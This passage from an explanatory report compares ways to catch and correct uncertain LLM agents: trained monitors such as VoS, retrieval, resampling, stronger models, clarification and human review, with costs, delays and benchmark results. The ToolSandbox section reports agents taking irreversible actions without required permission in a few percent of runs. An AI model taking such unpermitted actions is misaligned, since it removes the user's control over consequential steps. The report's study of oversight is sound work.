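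The system tries budgets of 5, 10, 20 and 30 percent and keeps the one with the highest score on the training runs. The system may exceed this budget on new tasks, partly because it retrains the final monitor on all the training runs after setting the threshold. Raising the budget to 100 percent, which allows VoS to intervene in almost every run, reduced its gain in 9 of 12 settings.

#### Results

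The table compares VoS with the triggers from AUQ and ReDAct, using each benchmark's own score out of 100.

| Benchmark and agent | No correction | AUQ trigger, during run | ReDAct, during run | VoS, during run | VoS, after run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AppWorld, Gemma | 69.0 | 69.2 | 69.4 | 73.6 | 73.4 |
| AppWorld, Qwen | 65.5 | 65.1 | 64.3 | 66.6 | 66.5 |
| ALFWorld, Gemma | 74.5 | 74.9 | 76.1 | 82.6 | 85.2 |
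| ALFWorld, Qwen | 52.5 | 68.2 | 69.4 | 71.1 | 78.4 |
| WebShop, Gemma | 66.7 | 67.7 | 68.6 | 72.6 | 72.3 |
| WebShop, Qwen | 62.5 | 61.4 | 64.2 | 65.6 | 67.1 |

VoS improved the score in all 12 settings, by an average of 7.8 points. It beat the best of five earlier triggers in 11 settings, and its average lead across all 12 was 2.9 points. The exception was Qwen on WebShop during the run, where DIAL's trigger scored 66.0.

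Much of both averages comes from Qwen on ALFWorld. The two gains there make up nearly half of the total, and the other ten average 4.9 points. Qwen failed almost half of these tasks on its own, so almost any help was useful. A single correction to every run raised its score to 69.0, close to what VoS achieved during the run. On AppWorld, where Qwen did better on its own, correcting every run lowered its score by 9.9 points, while VoS raised it by about one.

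Some of the improvement comes from trying again rather than from the advice. Li's team also sent the agent back to the same steps without a message. For Gemma on ALFWorld after the run, retrying alone accounted for 5.7 of the 10.7 points. For Qwen on AppWorld during the run, it accounted for the whole gain. With this effect subtracted, VoS was still the best method in 10 of the 12 settings.

The comparison also covers only the methods' triggers. The researchers left out AUQ's memory and its three proposals, and replaced DIAL's extra computation with memory-based guidance, so the result doesn't show that VoS would beat the original AUQ or DIAL.

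Comparing monitors trained to predict different things gives clearer evidence for training on outcomes. After the run on AppWorld with Gemma, a monitor trained to predict failure scored 69.3, barely above the agent alone. Training on whether a correction would help gave 70.8, on which steps were wrong 71.6, and on the measured change in score 73.4. In *Calibration Is Not Control*, the advantage of training on outcomes also held at six evenly spaced points in each ALFWorld run. Training on outcomes fell short of the best decision there by an average of 0.09, compared with 0.29 for a trigger based on failure risk and 0.26 for handing over every time.

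### What this kind of monitor requires

VoS needs token probabilities, so Li and colleagues tested it only on open-weight models of moderate size. The model's stated confidence was a poor substitute for these probabilities. Gemma stated a confidence of 1.0 at 86 percent of its steps, and a monitor that used only stated confidence gained at most about a third as much on AppWorld as VoS did. The results may not carry over to the largest commercial agents, which fail on different tasks and may respond differently to advice.

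Running the monitor takes fairly little computation. Most of the signals come from probabilities that the agent has already computed, and P(True) takes about 35 extra tokens per step if the system has stored the earlier context. If the system has to read that context again, P(True) takes about as many tokens as the agent's own step. One correction per run gives most of the benefit. In tests on AppWorld with Gemma that allowed up to five corrections, the first gave at least 70 percent of the best gain for every method that improved the score.

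Producing the training data takes the most work, because the developer has to rerun the agent from every step with every kind of correction. The developer also needs new data for each new agent, benchmark or kind of correction. Zhang and colleagues found in their ALFWorld tests that doing only a quarter of the extra runs, chosen by uncertainty, kept 92 percent of the gain. Li and colleagues trained and tested each monitor on tasks from the same benchmark, so their results don't show how well a monitor would work on a new kind of task.

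Going back after a run also requires an environment that the system can restore. This is easy in a simulated shop and often possible with files under version control. But rewinding the agent doesn't take back a payment or an email, so for such actions the monitor has to intervene during the run. VoS gained 6.9 points on average when it intervened during the run, compared with 8.7 when it could wait until the end.

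## Which intervention suits which kind of doubt, and at what price?

Having a model check its own answer costs less than a cent, while a few minutes of a person's time cost several dollars. A trigger that fires on half of all answers might be affordable in one case and absurd in the other. The system pays for the signal on every question and for the action only when the trigger fires, so

average cost per question = cost of the signal + share triggered × cost of the action

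The price of one extra right answer is this amount divided by the gain in right answers per question, which is, as before, p·r − (1 − p)·d.

The extra computation an intervention requires includes all the later work it causes. When Li and colleagues corrected agents running on Gemma, producing the corrections took at most 11 percent of the extra computation. The rest went into the additional steps the agents then took.

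### Pricing the 1,000-answer example

In the invented example from earlier, a trigger flags 480 of 1,000 answers, and the intervention corrects 48 wrong answers but makes 36 right ones wrong. The net gain is 12 correct answers, or 0.012 per question.

In November 2026, Anthropic's *Pricing* listed Claude Sonnet 5.5 at $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written. OpenAI's *Flagship models* gave the same prices for GPT-6.1 Sol, and both companies charged $10 per 1,000 web searches. According to the US Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Employer Costs for Employee Compensation* (2026), an hour of work cost American employers an average of $49.46 in June 2026, including benefits.

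Suppose each question and each answer is 500 tokens long. One answer then costs 0.6 cents. A search costs 1 cent, reading two average web pages of 2,500 tokens each costs another cent, and answering again costs 0.6 cents. The stronger model in the table is Claude Fable 5.2, which costs four times as much per token as Sonnet.

| Action on each flagged answer | Cost of one action | Cost of 480 | Price of one extra right answer |
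|---|---|---|---|
| The model checks its own answer | 0.7 cents | $3.36 | $0.28 |
| A stronger model answers | 2.4 cents | $11.52 | $0.96 |
| One search and a new answer | 2.6 cents | $12.48 | $1.04 |
| Five further samples | 3.0 cents | $14.40 | $1.20 |
| A person spends three minutes | $2.47 | $1,187 | $98.92 |

The last column assumes that every action gains the same 12 answers, which is unfair to the human reviewer. A reviewer who corrected 80 percent of the 120 flagged errors and introduced no new ones would gain 96 answers at about $12 each. That is still about 12 times the price per answer gained by searching, but review may be the better choice. If each error costs the company $50, searching saves $600 for $12, while review saves $4,800 for $1,187.

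The table also leaves out the cost of the signal, which is roughly zero for token probabilities. Semantic entropy with ten samples would cost $60 for the 1,000 questions, not counting the cost of comparing the samples. This would add $5 to the cost of each extra right answer, nearly five times what the search adds.

A cheaper signal can also cost about as much as it saves. In the tests by Sah and colleagues, the confidence trigger skipped about 21 percent of the searches, which saves 0.21 cents per question at current prices, but it used about 340 more tokens per question than always searching. At Sonnet's prices, those tokens would cost 0.07 cents if the model only read them and 0.34 cents if it wrote them all.

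#### The same calculation with measured gains

Guo and colleagues report enough detail to calculate the cost of each extra right answer on MuSiQue, whose questions require several linked facts. They priced the model's output tokens at $2.19 per million, the rate for the full-size DeepSeek-R1, and left out search fees. The last column below adds a fee of one cent per search.

| Method | Exactly right (%) | Searches per question | Cost of written tokens | Price of one extra right answer |
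|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 41.2 | 0 | 1.8 cents | – |
| One search at the start | 52.6 | 1.0 | 2.0 cents | 10 cents |
| Search at fixed intervals (IRCoT) | 58.3 | 3.4 | 2.5 cents | 24 cents |
| Trained trigger (ReaLM-Retrieve) | 63.5 | 1.8 | 2.1 cents | 9 cents |

The trained trigger gained almost twice as many right answers as a single search at the start, at about the same price per answer gained. These prices are about a tenth of the $1.04 in the invented example, mostly because the model got more than half of the questions wrong without searching, so a much larger share of the searches corrected a wrong answer. The prices leave out the cost of reading the search results and of training the trigger.

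Resampling looks worse for a model like this one, which wrote about 8,400 tokens per answer even without searching. At $10 per million tokens, five further answers of that length would cost 42 cents, while the fee for a search would still be one cent.

### How long the user waits

In Guo's tests, the average answer took 12.4 seconds without searching, 13.2 seconds with one search at the start and 18.7 seconds with searches at fixed intervals. These averages don't show how long the slowest answers took, and few studies of these interventions report that.

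An average delay can hide large differences between users. In the invented example, the system leaves 52 percent of answers alone, so the median user might notice no extra wait, while nearly half of users wait for a search or a person. Resampling in parallel has a similar problem, because the system must wait for the slowest sample. If 5 percent of answers take more than 30 seconds, the chance that at least one of five independent samples takes that long is 1 − 0.95⁵, or about 23 percent.

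Delays are much longer when the action needs a person. At three minutes each, 480 reviews take 24 hours of work, so one reviewer couldn't finish them in a day. Even a reviewer who can keep up will sometimes have a queue. The table uses the simplest standard model of a queue, with one reviewer, requests that arrive at random, and reviews that vary in length but average three minutes. The delays in the table include the review itself.

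| Share of time the reviewer is busy | Median delay | Delay exceeded by the slowest 5 percent |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes | 18 minutes |
| 90% | 21 minutes | 90 minutes |
| 95% | 42 minutes | 3 hours |

A request that arrives after the reviewer goes home waits until morning, whatever the median review time is. An organisation that wants fast reviews therefore has to pay reviewers for some idle time or send them fewer cases.

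Waiting for a person costs little in computing. Anthropic charges $0.08 per hour for a running session of its hosted agents and nothing while the agent waits for a person. But a long pause can make resuming more expensive. Anthropic stores a copy of the text the model has already processed, which expires after five minutes or an hour, depending on what the developer paid for. With 200,000 tokens of context, resuming Claude Opus 5.5 costs 4 cents if the copy still exists and 80 cents if the model has to read everything again.

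### Six interventions compared

The costs in this table use the same assumptions as the invented example. The cost of asking the user for clarification is 15 seconds of their time, valued at the average US labour cost.

| Intervention | Doubt it addresses | Cost | Usual delay | Measured gain | How it does harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieval | Missing or outdated facts | 2.6 cents | About a second, plus any rewriting | F1 up 6.6 points when always searching, 8.2 with a confidence trigger (Sah and colleagues) | A misleading page replaces a right answer |
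| Resampling | Unstable reasoning | 3 cents for five samples | One more answer, if in parallel | 5.8 points from a vote among three, 11.5 among nine (Huang and colleagues) | The vote favours an error that the model repeats |
| Changed prompt, such as a request to revise | Slips that the model can check | 0.7 cents | One more answer | From −1.3 to +30.4 points for one model, depending on the task (Stav and colleagues) | The model abandons a right answer |
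| Stronger model | Limited ability | 2.4 cents | One answer from the stronger model | 12.5 points, of which random handovers gave 8.7 (Piatrashyn and colleagues) | Help comes after the important mistake |
| Clarification | Ambiguous request | 21 cents of the user's time | Seconds if the user is there, possibly hours if not | 20 points on ambiguous instructions, almost none on clear ones (Yuan and colleagues) | Needless questions interrupt the user |
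| Expert review | Cases where the expert knows more | $2.47 for three minutes | Minutes to days | No comparable figure; paid testers refused 13.6 percent of dangerous commands (Anthropic) | A tired reviewer approves an error |

Few studies compare searching, resampling and human review on the same questions. The gains in the table come from different models and tasks, some years apart, so a larger gain in one row doesn't mean that intervention works better. The table is more useful for ruling out interventions that don't suit a given kind of doubt. For example, a search can't reveal which of two rooms the user meant, and five more samples can't supply a fact the model never learned.

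### Asking, searching or acting from the same point

Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Agents' Last Doubt*, come closest to a direct comparison, though they tested neither resampling nor expert review. They used ToolSandbox, a simulated environment where an agent uses software tools on behalf of a simulated user. At 1,036 points in the agents' runs, they saved the state of the environment and tried each available option from there. The options were to ask the user, look something up, take a reversible action or take an irreversible one. The agent then continued to the end as usual, which gave 3,115 outcomes. The researchers scored each one as

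success − λ × cost of the interaction − η × critical error

where λ and η set how heavily costs and errors count. A critical error is an irreversible action taken without the required permission.

Asking a question didn't make the rest of the run much safer. Critical errors occurred in 4.3 percent of runs that continued from a question, 4.8 percent from a search, and 3.4 percent from a reversible action. After the forced choice, the agent went back to its usual behaviour, so it could still act without permission a few steps later.

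Liu's team trained a small model, SURE-Act, on these outcomes to choose among the options during a run. With Qwen3-4B as the agent, it raised the overall ToolSandbox score by up to 0.0575 on a scale from 0 to 1. It also beat rules adapted from two earlier methods by about 0.15 and 0.14. These margins are much larger than SURE-Act's gain, so the rules seem to have done worse than no intervention.

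The results depended heavily on how often the controller stepped in. Only one of the five limits the researchers tried on its interventions still showed a benefit after they adjusted for the mix of tasks. That limit returns control to the agent for the rest of the run once the controller has chosen the same kind of action three times in a row. The training data include only one run of each option, so luck probably decided some of the comparisons that SURE-Act learned from. The average gain was positive for all three agents, but they were small models with 4 to 14 billion parameters.

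### Matching the remedy to the doubt

*Interpretable Uncertainty for Adaptive Retrieval and Reasoning in Question Answering* (Dey, Ounis and McDonald, 2026) proposes diagnosing why a model is unsure before choosing a remedy, and it distinguishes two kinds of doubt. A model may be unable to name the head coach of Forest Green Rovers, a small English football club, because its training data hardly mention him. It may be unsure about Chelsea's coach because the training data name several, each of whom once held the job. The paper proposes searching in the first case and longer reasoning in the second, so that the model can list the candidates and pick the most recent.

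Two probes on the model's hidden states would distinguish these cases without sampling. One would estimate how often the fact appears in the training data, and a low count would trigger a search. The other would estimate the entropy of the competing versions of the fact, and a high value would trigger more reasoning. If neither condition is met, the model answers directly. The paper doesn't specify what to do if both are met.

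Dey and colleagues haven't yet tested the probes or the reasoning branch. In a preliminary experiment, they used existing signals to decide when an old model, Llama 2 7B, should search to answer questions from the Natural Questions dataset. With semantic entropy as the signal, the system did 5.9 percent better than never searching and 3.3 percent better than always searching. With a measure based on token entropy, the gains were 4.7 and 2.1 percent. These results support selective search for that model, but they don't show that separating the two kinds of doubt helps.

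The Chelsea example also shows how matching the intervention to the kind of doubt could fail. If the club has changed its coach since the model was trained, the old names conflict just as strongly, and more reasoning would lead the model to the latest of them, which is now wrong. A search could find the right name whether or not the coach has changed.

Suppose the right remedy repairs 40 percent of errors and any other remedy repairs 10 percent. Matching the remedy to the diagnosed cause then beats always using the same remedy only if the diagnosis is right more often than the most common cause occurs. On ConfuseBench, described earlier, the best model picked the right remedy in 55 percent of cases, and the most common cause accounted for about 38 percent. At those rates, matching would repair about 27 of every 100 errors, while always using the remedy for the most common cause would repair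 about 21. But in a product where missing facts cause 70 percent of the errors, always searching would repair 31 of every 100, more than matching would at 55 percent accuracy.

The evidence from agents is discouraging so far. Li and colleagues found that choosing among four corrections by their estimated value did no better than always using the same one. Their test isn't decisive, because all four corrections were messages to the agent and the signals weren't designed to identify the cause of a doubt.

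Other results suggest that the kind of doubt matters, as it did for the questions that Yuan's robot asked. In Guo's tests, 31 percent of the failures in which searching harmed the reasoning came from searches made while the model was still exploring approaches, and 18 percent came from evidence that contradicted well-grounded reasoning. The trained trigger's lead over searching at fixed intervals also grew with the number of facts a question required, from 3.2 points with two facts to 8.4 with four.

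When a system has few options, even choosing the best one every time has limited benefit. In Sah's tests, the confidence trigger averaged an F1 of 0.483. Using the known answers to make the better choice between searching and not searching for each question would have raised that only to 0.523.

### Cheap checks first, a person last

A system can also try the cheapest remedy first, without diagnosing the doubt, and pass on only the cases that still look doubtful. In the invented example, suppose the system runs a search for each of the 480 flagged answers, checks the answers again, and sends the 100 most doubtful to a person, who corrects 40 errors and introduces no new ones. The searches cost $12 and the reviews $247. Together they gain 52 right answers at about $5 each, compared with about $12 each when the reviewer from the earlier calculation sees all 480.

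But that reviewer gained 96 right answers. The additional 44 cost $927, or about $21 each, so full review is still the better choice if a right answer is worth more than that. The figures for both reviewers are optimistic, and the second check would miss errors that the model made confidently because of a misleading page.

Fanconi and van der Schaar (2025), in *Towards a Cascaded LLM Framework for Cost-effective Human-AI Decision-Making*, tested a sequence that ends with an expert. A Llama model with 1 billion parameters answers first. If its confidence is too low, a version with 8 billion parameters answers instead. If the system is too uncertain at either stage, it passes the question to the expert, so some questions skip the larger model.

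In one study, a larger model was better at judging a small model's answers than the small model itself. The larger model was asked whether each answer was correct, and the system used the probability it gave to "yes". With this check, the accuracy gained per unit of extra cost on the easier of two sets of school science questions was 118 percent higher than from switching every question to the larger model. On the harder set, it was 38 percent higher. When the small model checked its own answers, using the two models in sequence was no more cost-effective than switching every question. On two sets of medical questions, neither way of checking gave a clear advantage.

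Having the stronger model check every answer saves money only if checking is much cheaper than answering. At current prices, a question costs 0.6 cents for Sonnet to answer and 2.4 cents for Claude Fable 5.2, and Fable could check Sonnet's answer for about 0.8 cents. If Fable then replaced 48 percent of the answers, the average cost would be 0.6 + 0.8 + 0.48 × 2.4, or about 2.6 cents per question, which is more than using Fable for everything. With Claude Haiku 5.5 as the first model, at one eightieth of Fable's price, the average would be about 2.0 cents at the same replacement rate.

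Fanconi and van der Schaar tested the whole sequence with a penalty of 1 for a wrong answer, 0.1 for handing a question to the expert, and a small amount for computation. The system adjusted its thresholds as it received the expert's answers. Over 1,000 questions, it had a lower total penalty than either model alone on three of the four question sets, even though each model could also hand questions to the expert. The exception was a set of US medical exam questions. The answer key served as the expert, so the test did not include the mistakes or fatigue of a human reviewer. If a review costs $2.47, these penalties imply that a wrong answer costs about $25. A company whose errors cost less should send fewer questions to a person.

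Two of the systems described earlier, *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* and Belief-Augmented Generation, are shorter combinations that researchers have tested as a whole. Anthropic tested Claude Code's automatic check and the human reviewers separately, not one after the other.
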